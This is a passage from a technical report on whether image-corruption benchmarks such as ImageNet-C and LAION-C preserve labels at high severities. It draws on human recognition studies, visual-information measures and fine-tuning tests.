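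At least some of the labels are recoverable. On the hardest sequences, the unadapted ResNet-50 is right 1.5% of the time. The best method Press and colleagues tested, which lets the model adapt and regularly resets it to its original state, is right 9.6% of the time. The adapted model had no access to the labels, so the additional correct answers must come from information in the images. About nine in ten answers are still wrong, and it is not known how many of the misclassified images are unreadable.

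The benchmark remains in use. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) describes its three difficulties as source-model accuracies of 0%, 20% and 40%, which are rounder than the original targets. The paper also describes a set of corruptions selected for source-model accuracy below 10%, to keep the difficulty consistent. Selecting for low accuracy favours corruptions that destroy the label, if there are any.

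### Levels set by measurements of the image

The other approach sets severity levels by measuring the images instead of a network's answers. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) created corruptions that account for scene depth, so fog thickens with distance and a blur can leave in-focus areas sharp. Their ImageNet version, ImageNet-3DCC, uses depth estimated by a neural network, but they describe the calibration for a different collection, 16,000 test images from the Taskonomy dataset, which include scene geometry. Where a corruption had a counterpart in the older benchmark, such as motion blur, they set each level so that the average SSIM over all images was the same in both. They kept the SSIM of the other five-level corruptions in a similar range.

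Matching levels this way carries over the old scale, including any problems at its highest severities. SSIM also doesn't account for where the object is. Two of the new corruptions are near focus, which blurs the background, and far focus, which blurs the foreground. In a portrait of a dog in front of a bookcase, near focus leaves the dog sharp and far focus blurs it. Both versions could have the same SSIM, even though only the far-focus one puts the label at risk.

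*AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tests systems that look for missing people in drone pictures, under nine corruptions at three levels each. Vinaykumar and Kamasani pair each corruption with a measurable quantity, such as average brightness for low light or the proportion of the picture covered for standing water, and state which way it should change with severity. The average over 20 fixed images only has to move in that direction from level to level. Eight corruptions pass. The exception is rain, which has no suitable measure because the streaks add edges while the blur around them removes edges, so its levels are based on the program's settings and a visual check.

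Vinaykumar and Kamasani point out that a single image may go against the average, and they don't claim that equal levels of different corruptions are equally hard. At level 3, for example, smoke and dust leave almost the same contrast (0.0475 and 0.0489, respectively), but on one of the two datasets, the detector YOLOv11 finds 39% of the people in smoke and only 6% in dust.

### Why a rising scale does not protect the label

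A monotone scale orders images by damage, but that order alone doesn't show where the object stops being identifiable, which is what label preservation depends on. A scale of five barely visible hazes, all of which leave the frog obvious, could pass a test of monotonicity, and so could one that starts with a picture already reduced to static and adds more at each level. Monotonicity can also hold on average while individual photographs improve, as the dark picture of the cat does.

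Falling accuracy is also an unreliable sign that an image has lost its label. The strongest low-light setting in *AegisBench* leaves 4.5% of the original light, which the paper likens to dim dusk, and all three detectors found nobody in either dataset at that setting. After training on the milder levels, they found between 6% and 19% of the people at the strongest one, so some labels were still recoverable when the detectors scored zero.

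When each severity level further distorts the one before it, a result at one level supports inferences about the others. Leaving aside clipping and file compression, Gaussian noise at level 2 is equivalent to level 1 plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.089. By the data-processing inequality, the label cannot be easier to recover at level 2 than at level 1. A successful recognition test at level 4 would therefore give good reason to trust levels 1 to 3. This reasoning fails for the elastic transformation, because its level 3 is not a further distortion of level 2. For any corruption, the reasoning also requires that someone has tested at least one level.

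## At which severities do people still recognise the object?

Several experiments have measured how well people recognise objects in noisy, blurred or faded photographs. Most of the researchers wanted to compare people with neural networks, not to check a benchmark's labels, but their settings overlap enough with ImageNet-C's to give a rough estimate of the severity at which people stop recognising its objects. The results depend heavily on how long people see each picture and how many classes they choose from.

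### How the tests work

In a forced-choice test, a person sees one picture and must pick a class from a fixed list. The list usually has no "don't know" option, so people have to name a class, as a classifier does. Blind guesses are right one time in 16 with 16 classes (6.25%), but only one time in a thousand with all of ImageNet's classes (0.1%). If people recognise a share p of the pictures and guess blindly on the rest, then with k classes

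accuracy = p + (1 − p) / k

The same accuracy therefore means different things in different tests.

| Number of classes | Share recognised if accuracy is 60% |
|---|---|
| 2 | 20% |
| 7 | 53% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 16 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 60% |

People seldom guess at random, so even these corrected figures are likely to be too high. Someone who can tell only that the picture shows an animal may have five of the 16 classes left to choose from, and would then guess right 20% of the time.

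The usual list of 16 categories comes from *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018). Five of the categories are animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five are vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six are everyday objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). These are the words people naturally use; most would call a German shepherd a dog, for example. Each category covers one or more ImageNet classes, but together they contain only about a fifth of the dataset's training images and exclude objects such as frogs and teapots.

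Each picture stays on the screen for 200 milliseconds, and then a mask of random noise replaces it for another 200. The mask limits the feedback that higher areas of the brain send to lower ones in the later stages of seeing. Standard image classifiers have no such feedback, so Geirhos and colleagues used the mask to make the comparison fair. The time limit is sensible for that purpose, but a test meant only to check labels wouldn't need one, because a label can be right even if a person takes a full second to recognise the object.

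Viewing conditions matter too. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) checked the eyesight of 90 people and tested them in a darkened laboratory, on a calibrated screen 107 cm away. Each picture was 224 pixels across and about 5.6 cm wide, which is 3 degrees of the visual field at that distance. A single pixel was slightly smaller than the finest detail normal eyesight can resolve, so the eye averaged away some of the pixel noise. Crowd workers sit at uncontrolled distances from their screens, so the same file may look smoother to one of them than to another.

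Crowdsourced studies can recruit many more participants than laboratory studies. The 90 laboratory participants gave 85,120 answers, or about 946 each. For *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) recruited 7,718 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, who gave about 16 answers each. Laboratory studies precisely measure how a few trained observers perform under ideal conditions, while crowdsourced studies give a better average over the people who might have labelled the images originally.

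### Dog breeds under noise and blur

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, set people a harder task but gave them unlimited time. Fifteen Mechanical Turk workers had to tell apart ten of ImageNet's dog breeds. They first viewed 25 labelled photographs of each breed, which they could consult again during the test. On clean images they took a median of six seconds each and averaged 92.9% accuracy, so they disagreed with the label on about 7% of undamaged photographs even with examples available. Dodge and Karam dropped one participant, who scored 8%.

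The distorted images had Gaussian noise or Gaussian blur at five strengths each. The standard deviation of the noise ranged from 40 to 200 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Dodge and Karam went this high because people in preliminary tests still classified the dogs very accurately at 100. On the same scale, the Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C has standard deviations of about 20, 31, 46, 66 and 97. People who take their time can therefore probably tell these ten breeds apart even at ImageNet-C's level 5, though the full dataset has 120 breeds.

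Dodge and Karam found that human accuracy fell faster under blur than under noise, while the networks showed the opposite pattern. These rates are hard to compare because blur and noise were increased along separate scales, with no equivalence between their steps. The blur range extends well beyond ImageNet-C's. A defocus disk of radius r spreads light about as widely as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of r/2, so ImageNet-C's defocus levels 1 to 5 correspond to standard deviations of roughly 1.5 to 5 pixels. Dodge and Karam tested standard deviations of 2 to 10 pixels. If their images were of similar size, all of ImageNet-C's defocus blur falls in or just below the milder half of their range.

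Dodge and Karam's procedure inflates human accuracy at every distortion level except the strongest. People saw each image at its strongest distortion first. If they named the breed correctly, Dodge and Karam assumed that they would also have been right at every milder level. If not, the image came back later with less distortion. This order stops people from recognising a distorted image by remembering a clearer version, but it also gives them a new guess at each level, and a lucky guess counts as correct at all the milder levels. Someone guessing at random would score 10% at the strongest level, 19% at the next, and 41% at the mildest of the five.

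### Sixteen classes in the laboratory

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues ran twelve experiments, most of them with five or six people, and collected 82,880 answers. Four of the experiments resemble ImageNet-C. One reduced contrast in eight steps from 100% to 1%, one added uniform noise (in which all values within a fixed range are equally likely), one blurred the image with a low-pass filter, and one used a high-pass filter to remove everything except fine detail. The contrast experiment covers the range of all five ImageNet-C levels, which reduce contrast to between 40% and 5%.

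People did better than the three networks in all four experiments, by a small margin for low contrast and a larger one for noise and both filters. Their answers stayed spread about evenly over the 16 classes as the images got worse, whereas ResNet-152 classified nearly every image as a bottle under strong noise. If people had favoured one class when guessing, their scores would have made that class look recognisable long after the object had disappeared.

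The noise results don't transfer directly to ImageNet-C because Geirhos and colleagues converted the photographs to greyscale and reduced their contrast to 30% before adding noise. The same amount of noise then gives a signal-to-noise ratio about 10.5 dB lower than in a full-contrast photograph. Matching the two benchmarks by noise strength alone would therefore make ImageNet-C's images seem much harder than they are.

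A threshold is more useful than people's lead over a network for judging whether they can still recognise the objects. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), estimates the strength at which accuracy falls to 50% by interpolating linearly between the two nearest strengths tested. By the formula above, 50% accuracy with 16 classes means that people recognised about 47% of the objects and guessed the rest. At that strength, more than half of the images would inherit a label for an object that people could no longer recognise under the test conditions.

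The 2018 study also found that networks trained directly on one kind of distortion consistently beat people on it. People can therefore fail to recognise objects in images that still contain enough information to identify them. With uniform noise of medium strength, such a network was more than 70% accurate, while networks trained on other distortions were only 11% to 14% accurate. The labels were evidently still recoverable from many images that the other networks misclassified.

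In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the twelve experiments, showing the same images to several people so that results could be compared image by image. They also added five datasets of sketches, silhouettes and other altered styles. The best models by then matched or beat human accuracy on most of the datasets, including uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering, but people were still more accurate on low-pass filtering.

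Showing everyone the same images also made it possible to measure whether people fail on the same ones. Geirhos and colleagues call this error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two people agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong, and the expected agreement is how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracies. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026), which still uses these data as its human reference, puts κ between people at about 0.39. If two people were each right on 70% of the images, they would agree on 58% by chance, and a κ of 0.39 would raise this to about 74%. On the remaining quarter, one of them would recognise the object and the other wouldn't. An image near the threshold is therefore recognisable to some people and not to others, so one viewer's response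 can't settle whether its label has been preserved.

### How much damage do people tolerate?

Noise strength and blur radius have no common unit, and the same setting affects different photographs differently. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, therefore measured the damage to each picture separately. Their measure of visual degradation, which they call visual change (Δv), builds on visual information fidelity (VIF). VIF estimates how much information a viewer could extract from the changed picture, as a share of what the viewer could extract from the original. In the form that Shen and colleagues use,

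Δv = max(0, 1 − VIF)

A Δv of 0 means the picture looks as good as the original or better, and a Δv of 1 means all its visual information is gone. In one set of examples, a trace of frost gives 0.005, heavier frost 0.71 and very heavy frost 0.96. VIF compares the two pictures place by place and suits changes such as noise, blur and fading. Shen and colleagues exclude changes of geometry, so Δv does not apply to ImageNet-C's elastic transformation.

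Hu and colleagues asked about 2,000 crowd workers whether a photograph contained a car. The workers saw each photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. Each of the eight kinds of change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered images, and five people judged every image. No one saw two versions of the same photograph. Hu and colleagues then looked for the Δv at which accuracy first fell significantly below that on the originals. They repeated part of the experiment with the much smaller images in CIFAR-10.

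| Change | Limit on ImageNet | Limit on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | not tested |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Colour shift (RGB) | 0.82 | not tested |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | not tested |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.60 |
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | not tested |

(The paper's text gives 0.80 for brightness on ImageNet, not 0.87.) Most of the ImageNet limits are high. With defocus blur, people did as well as on clean photographs until almost all the visual information was gone. This is understandable, because a large dark shape on a grey strip is enough to suggest a car, and the only alternative was "not a car". The limits on CIFAR-10 are lower in all four cases, so a limit from one dataset may not hold for another.

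These limits also depend on the size of the experiment, because with more participants a smaller drop in accuracy would be statistically significant and the limits would be lower. Each limit is the highest severity at which five judgements per image showed no clear loss of accuracy, and recognition may begin to fail below it.

Hu and colleagues compared the limits of what people tolerated with the damage in a sample of ImageNet-C images. The benchmark's whole range of Gaussian noise, defocus blur and frost was within those limits, and people could still spot a car under the strongest Gaussian noise. The range for brightness went beyond the limits. On this evidence, some of the brightness images had become too hard for people, although brightness looks harmless and has the lowest error rate for AlexNet.

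### The human curve

Shen and colleagues combined this measure of damage with the 16-class test and applied it to 14 corruptions. Nine come from ImageNet-C: three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), four kinds of blur (glass, defocus, motion and Gaussian), brightness and frost. Eight of these nine are among the benchmark's fifteen main corruptions, and Gaussian blur is one of its four extras. The other five of the 14 are uniform noise, two more kinds of blur and two colour changes.

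For each corruption, Shen and colleagues chose the strength at random over its whole range instead of using five preset levels. Participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a mask. They had to pass a qualification test and checks for careless answers, and gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted images and 50,000 on originals. Shen and colleagues sorted the images into narrow bins by Δv, calculated the accuracy in each bin and fitted a smooth curve that can only fall. The area under this curve is the average accuracy over all degrees of damage, with every degree weighted equally.

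All 14 curves have a similar shape, with accuracy declining slowly at first and then steeply once the damage passes a turning point. For noise, the turning point is at a Δv of about 0.8, so a photograph can lose most of its visual information and people will still name the object nearly as often as before.

The exact position of the bend is uncertain. Each corruption has about 5,000 answers spread over 40 bins, an average of 125 per bin. If the true accuracy in a bin is 50%, the measured value can easily be off by nine percentage points either way. Smoothing reduces these errors by drawing on neighbouring bins, but it also makes the bend look more gradual.

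The four kinds of noise gave almost the same human curve, and so did five kinds of blur: defocus, glass, Gaussian, median and plain blur. Motion blur, brightness and frost each had a curve of their own. Shen and colleagues treat two curves as the same if their 83% confidence intervals overlap. For two equally precise estimates, non-overlapping 83% intervals correspond roughly to a difference at the usual 5% significance level. Curves that overlap may still differ by an amount too small to detect. Because the noise curves are so similar, results for one kind of noise can stand in for another, which greatly reduces the human testing needed. The similarity also suggests that Δv captures most of how noise affects human recognition.

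Shen and colleagues define two scores that compare a model's curve with the human one. The Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI) measures how far the model keeps up with people, and the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI) how far it surpasses them:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people lead) / (area under the human curve)

MRSI = (area by which the model leads) / (area under the model's curve)

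Suppose people score 90% up to a Δv of 0.8 and 40% beyond it, while a model scores 80% and 50%. The area under the human accuracy curve is 0.80, and the area under the model's is 0.74. In the first part, the human area is larger by 0.08, so HMRI is 1 − 0.08/0.80, or 0.90. In the second part, the model's area is larger by 0.02, so MRSI is 0.02/0.74, or about 0.03.

HMRI handles lost labels better than ordinary accuracy does. When the object is no longer visible, people can only guess and score 6.25%, so a model can fall at most 6.25 points behind them. However, HMRI corrects averages and doesn't identify which images have lost their labels.

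### How much of the range ImageNet-C covers

Shen and colleagues also calculated Δv for the ImageNet-C images and their own test images, and counted how many of the bins contained at least 20 images from each set.

| Corruption | ImageNet-C | Shen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 59% | 100% |
| Gaussian blur | 56% | 97% |
| Defocus blur | 54% | 92% |
| Shot noise | 46% | 59% |
| Frost | 44% | 100% |
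| Gaussian noise | 44% | 87% |
| Impulse noise | 38% | 64% |
| Motion blur | 33% | 97% |
| Glass blur | 33% | 95% |

ImageNet-C has five times as many images per corruption but covers only 33% to 59% of the range. For Gaussian noise, it has almost no images below 0.5, so its "mild" noise already removes about half the visual information. This missing range can change which model looks better. Under Gaussian noise, one network trained on stylised images does better than a related one on ImageNet-C but worse over the full range of damage.

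A benchmark that left out the most damaged images would have low coverage but better labels, so low coverage is not in itself a fault for label preservation. With defocus blur, for example, ImageNet-C has no images with a Δv below 0.2 or above 0.8, and labels are most at risk in the missing upper range.

### Which levels lie past the turning point?

These results allow an estimate for some ImageNet-C levels. The estimates below are this report's own calculations, not published measurements.

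Gaussian noise covers 44% of the range and has almost no images below 0.5. If the covered part has no gaps, it runs from about 0.5 to 0.94. If the five levels also divide it evenly, level 4 would run from 0.76 to 0.85, which includes the turning point of 0.8, and level 5 would run from 0.85 to 0.94, entirely past it. The even division is a crude assumption, since the levels overlap from one photograph to another.

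The same estimate should apply to impulse noise, and probably to shot noise, because people respond to all these kinds of noise in much the same way. Impulse noise replaces a share q of the colour values with 0 or 1. In a photograph with an average brightness of 0.5 and a contrast of 0.25, this adds an average squared error of about 0.31q, which is equivalent to noise with a standard deviation of 0.23 at level 4 and 0.29 at level 5. Gaussian noise at the same levels has a standard deviation of about 0.25 and 0.32 after clipping, for mid-grey pixels.

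For contrast there is no 16-class curve from Shen and colleagues, but Hu and colleagues give a limit of 0.77 for cars. A simplified version of VIF shows where the levels lie in relation to it. If fading leaves a share g of the contrast, then

VIF = log(1 + g²R) / log(1 + R)

where R is the strength of the original detail relative to the noise in the viewer's own visual system. Fading weakens coarse and fine detail equally, so a single formula is enough for a rough answer. The table gives Δv for faint, medium and strong detail, with illustrative values of R.

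| Level | Contrast left | R = 50 | R = 300 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 5% | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Level 5 exceeds the limit of 0.77 in every column, level 4 exceeds it only where the detail is faint, and levels 1 to 3 never exceed it. The limit is uncertain, though. Hu and colleagues also looked for the point at which people's answers begin to differ from those for the original images, and for contrast they put it at 0.28. Two such different limits from one experiment suggest that the contrast results were noisy.

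| Corruption | Estimated levels past the human limit | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5, part of 4 | 16-class curve |
| Impulse and shot noise | probably 5, part of 4 | same human curve as Gaussian noise |
| Contrast | 5, part of 4 | car test and simplified VIF |
| Brightness | some images, probably at the upper levels | car test |
| Defocus blur | none for cars, uncertain for finer classes | car test |
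| Frost | none for cars, uncertain for finer classes | car test |
| Glass and motion blur, JPEG | no estimate | position of the levels unknown |
| Zoom blur, snow, fog, elastic, pixelation | no estimate | no matching human test |

There is some basis for an estimate for seven corruptions, or 35 of the 75 conditions, but not for the other 40. In four of those 35 conditions, most images appear to be past the limit, and in at least four more, some of them do.

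Past the turning point, accuracy has begun to fall steeply, but many people may still be able to name the object. In Dodge and Karam's pilot, for example, participants classified dogs very accurately at about the noise strength of level 5. Like the other whole-image measures, Δv also doesn't account for where the object is.

### What short exposure and broad classes do to the limit

People recognise objects less accurately after a 200-millisecond exposure than they would with more time, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge in their 2021 study. Someone with time to study a noisy picture, such as a person checking a benchmark's labels, may find one ear, look for the other, and work out the animal from there. The turning point of 0.8 for noise is therefore probably too low for unhurried viewers, who can still recognise the object in some images beyond it.

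Broad classes have the opposite effect. In the 16-class test, a viewer of the blurred husky can answer "dog" and be right, while someone guessing among ImageNet's 120 breeds would be right less than 1% of the time. The noise limit was 0.91 when people decided only between car and not-car, and about 0.8 with 16 classes. These limits fit the pattern, although the two experiments defined them differently.

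People can struggle to distinguish similar classes in distorted images even without a time limit. In *Seeing eye-to-eye?*, van Dyck and Gruber (2020) taught 65 people to distinguish seven ImageNet classes of monkeys, apes and lemurs, then let them answer at their own pace. Median accuracy was 85.7% on natural photographs. A whirl effect that twisted the picture around its centre reduced this to 81.0% at the weakest setting, 76.2% at the middle one and 61.9% at the strongest. Corrected for guessing among seven classes, the first and last figures become 83% and 56%. The participants had seen only 15 examples of each class, so experts would surely have done better. Participants who chose the wrong class may still have recognised that the picture showed a primate.

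The stronger effect probably varies by class. The published limits are probably too strict for airplanes and elephants, because the broad class is close to the ImageNet class and the short exposure matters more. For dogs and birds, the limits are probably too lenient.

None of these experiments covers all 75 conditions or offers people all 1,000 classes. A test that did both would settle much of this, and the main obstacle is the effort it would take. Dodge and Karam cite an average of about one minute for a person to classify a clean photograph into ImageNet's classes. At that rate, one person would need about 125 hours to classify 100 images from each condition, and longer if corrupted images take more thought.

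## What follows when a model reads images that people cannot?

An image may still contain enough information to identify its class when people cannot recognise the object. In the 2018 laboratory study, networks trained on a distortion outperformed people on it, and Shen and colleagues found that a few models outperform people at extreme noise. It is harder to decide whether images that only a machine can read belong in a robustness benchmark. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful evidence in *LAION-C*. They compared people with models on six unfamiliar distortions, then trained a network on those distortions to find out how much class information was left.

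### Six artificial distortions

LAION is a family of public datasets of captioned web images, some with billions of entries. Li and colleagues argue that training on such collections already exposes models to blur, noise and compression. They therefore designed distortions that would be rare even on the web and applied them to ImageNet validation images at five levels.

| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
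|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a piece of another photograph of similar colour | 4-pixel tiles | 28-pixel tiles |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image as short coloured strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
| Glitched | shifts regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Luminance checkerboard | changes the brightness of the cells of a 14 × 14 grid in a checkerboard pattern | by 50 | by 150 to 255 |
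| Geometric shapes | lays squares, circles and stars over the image | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |

(The appendix describes the mosaic setting once as the number of tiles per side and once as the tile size. Only the tile size makes level 5 the hardest.)

Li and colleagues tuned the levels so that either people or ViT-B, a mid-sized vision network, would fall to chance at level 5. They used 16 broad classes, such as bird, boat, fruit and tool. They removed ambiguous photographs by hand, such as one of a dog with a ball, since "dog" and "ball" are both classes. This left 273 photographs per class and about 131,000 distorted images.

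Nineteen students gave 11,400 answers in a darkened booth. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, over ten times as long as in the earlier 16-class tests, then had two seconds to click on a class. They earned a small bonus for good scores. The practice rounds used other distortions, so nobody could learn the tested ones in advance. Each student worked on two of the six distortions, so about six people attempted each one. The "best human observer" in the published results is therefore a composite of the top scorers on different distortions.

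### Where models pull ahead

The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five levels. The last column shows the highest score among the 18 models the paper lists in detail, so the model can differ from row to row.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
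| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best person and the best model score similarly on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. On the other three distortions, the best model leads by 18 to 41 points.

These large leads probably have different causes. The checkerboard changes brightness but leaves most contours in place, so a network that handles light and dark cells separately can still find the object. Shapes and stickers hide the object. Li and colleagues estimate that the shapes cover 62% of it at level 1 and 93% at level 5, and that the stickers cover 66% and 92%.

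Models also fail on images that people find easy. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google, averaged 50.2% over the six distortions, slightly above the average person's 47.0%. Yet it mistook a fish under the mildest mosaic distortion for a dog, and described the dog's head and front legs.

### Training on the distortion as a test of the label

Low scores on LAION-C could mean that the distortions destroyed the labels. To check, Li and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-H, a large network pre-trained on LAION images. They trained it further on more than 336,000 images made by applying the same six distortions to ImageNet's training photographs. The table shows its accuracy on LAION-C, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

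| Distortion | All levels, before | All levels, after | Level 5, before | Level 5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 14.7 | 47.7 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 19.4 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 47.1 | 93.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 56.6 | 92.5 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | unclear | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | unclear | 14.3 |

(The two unclear entries reflect a conflict within the paper. The appendix's starting accuracies average 12.3% for shapes and 45.4% for stickers, which doesn't fit the main results. Its later figures for stickers average 61.0%, not 67.4%, so the value at level 5 is approximate.)

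None of the six distortion programs uses the image's class, and the network was trained on different photographs from those in the test. Any accuracy clearly above chance must therefore come from class information that survived the distortion. For vertical lines at level 5, the lowest achievable error is at most about 10%.

The test can show that a label is recoverable but not that it is lost, because a network that still fails may have needed better training. Li and colleagues describe the fine-tuned accuracies as an upper bound that no normal model can be expected to reach, but in their own results a smaller network, ViT-L, scored 98.6% on the checkerboard without any such fine-tuning, against 97.8% for the fine-tuned ViT-H. The fine-tuned scores are better read as a minimum for what is recoverable.

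Even so, the result for the strongest stickers is hard to reconcile with label preservation. The network's accuracy was 14.3%, which means that it recognised about 9% of the images after correction for guessing. Li and colleagues accept that stickers and mosaic may have been too difficult at the highest levels, but they still define all their distortions as covariate shift. That description is probably wrong for the strongest stickers.

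### Information about the class is not always a view of the object

At level 5, the mosaic's 28-pixel tiles divide a 224-pixel image into an eight-by-eight grid, preserving little more than the average colour of each of the 64 squares. The fine-tuned network still classifies 47.7% of these images correctly. Pale blue above dark blue, for example, suggests "boat" or "fish" rather than "chair", because people tend to photograph boats on water. Such colour cues help when there are only 16 classes, but they would help much less with ImageNet's 1,000.

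Li and colleagues write that the fine-tuned network probably relies on "un-human-like" or spurious features, and that models probably use background pixels when stickers cover nearly everything else. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) finds that recent multimodal models make fewer errors of every kind when they describe scenes in ordinary photographs, but can still rely on different parts of the picture than people do.

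A direct test would be to cover each object completely, leave the surroundings intact, and repeat the fine-tuning. If accuracy on the remaining backgrounds came close to 73.7%, the score for the strongest geometric shapes would be very weak evidence of object recognition, because the network would be using the surroundings to predict the label, as people do with the dog behind the black square.

### Should people set the limit?

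Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, make the case for human recognition as the limit. They reanalysed the human data that Geirhos and colleagues published in 2021 and replaced each distortion's own settings with a common scale of human difficulty:

Δ = (mean logit accuracy on distorted images − mean logit accuracy on clean images) / (standard deviation of logit accuracy on clean images)

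The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)). Suppose people score 95% on clean images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logit scale. A distortion that reduces accuracy to 60% then has a Δ of about −5, and one that reduces it to chance has a Δ of about −11. The scale uses people as its reference, whereas ImageNet-C's summary score uses AlexNet.

People did significantly better than chance in 54 of the 65 distorted conditions. The conditions at chance formed a separate group, which Xu and colleagues excluded because comparing the mistakes of people and models is uninformative when both fail entirely. The exclusion makes sense for that purpose, but their further claim, that these images lack sufficient information for recognition, does not follow from human scores. Those scores measure what people extract from an image, and something like the fine-tuning test is needed to find out what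 other information it contains.

Another reason to prefer images that people can read is that people can check them. A reviewer can notice that a label was wrong from the start, or that a sticker hides the whole object, only if the picture is still legible.

The opposing view is that a benchmark may test models on any information recoverable from an image. Li and colleagues deliberately included images that people find hard to perceive, whereas earlier benchmarks kept to conditions in which people excel. Such images have practical value because a car that detects a bus in fog too thick for its driver to see through is a better car. If one model finds the bus and another doesn't, the second has a weakness that better training could remove.

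Writers on comparative psychology also warn against taking human ability for granted. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) shows how a human reference point can bias the reading of an experiment. The warning applies to the ImageNet-C paper, which called classifiers "subhuman" without testing people on its images.

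Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies to these comparisons the distinction between competence, which is what a system knows or can do in principle, and performance, which is what it does in a particular test. Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing of gravity, yet they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one that rests on a surface. Poor motor control keeps them from showing what they know. The distinction can also help confirm a difference in competence. Researchers taught a chimpanzee sign language in case its vocal tract was the obstacle to speech, and it still did not learn the grammar.

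Firestone asks researchers to give machines human-like constraints, give people machine-like constraints, or adapt the task to each. He is mainly concerned with machines' failures, but the same caution applies to people's failures on LAION-C. The students sat with their chins on a rest at a fixed distance from the screen. Someone who stepped back from a mosaic, or squinted, could blur the tiles into a coarse picture and perhaps recognise it. The students also got no practice with the distortions, whereas the fine-tuned network had hundreds of thousands of examples. The network's success shows that the images still contain usable information, but its lead over people does not show that people could never learn to read them.

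There is therefore a stronger case for using recoverable information than human recognition to decide whether an image still has a right answer. But this standard is too lenient for a benchmark of object recognition, because a label guessed from the background also counts as recovered. People can also guess from the background in human recognition tests, so both kinds of test need a control with the object removed.

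### Do people and models fail on the same images?

Two systems can reach the same accuracy with different strategies, so *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) introduced error consistency, the chance-corrected agreement κ from the human tests, to compare people and networks. Convolutional networks, the standard type at the time, were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. Their consistency with people was close to zero, the level expected by chance, on line drawings and on images with conflicting shape and texture. Even a high κ would not prove that two systems make the same mistakes, because a person who calls a dog a cat and a network that calls it a chair count as agreeing.

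On LAION-C, κ between models and people ranges from 0 to about 0.4. Li and colleagues infer that even the most accurate models use strategies unlike those of people. This inference is weaker than it looks because only one person saw each image, so there is no κ between two people to compare these values with.

Unequal accuracy also limits κ, as Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, explain. For accuracies p and q,

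highest possible κ = (1 − |p − q| − e) / (1 − e), where e = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

On geometric shapes, the average person is right 34.3% of the time and the best model 81.0%. Even if the model recognised every image that people recognised, its κ with people could not exceed 0.22. A model that made no errors would have a κ of exactly zero. A low κ therefore results partly from the model's higher accuracy, and is weak evidence of how the model achieved it.

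Klein, who also co-wrote the LAION-C paper, and his colleagues reanalysed the 2021 data with confidence intervals. The gap between people and machines held up, but many differences between models did not. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer, since even 400 trials leave an interval about 0.2 wide.

LAION-C's comparison stops at models from 2024. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes from an earlier 16-class experiment with ten people. The models included versions of GPT-5 up to 5.5 and of Claude up to Opus 4.8. Thirty-four models were more accurate than the people. Four of these, led by Claude Opus 4.6, also had a κ with people of at least 0.49, the average between two people. The other 30 typically reached about 78% of that value.

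High accuracy and human-like errors can therefore occur together. But silhouettes keep the object's whole outline, and people named about 72% of them. The experiment updates the comparison for images that people can mostly read, but it does not show how the same models would do on images with 1,200 stickers.

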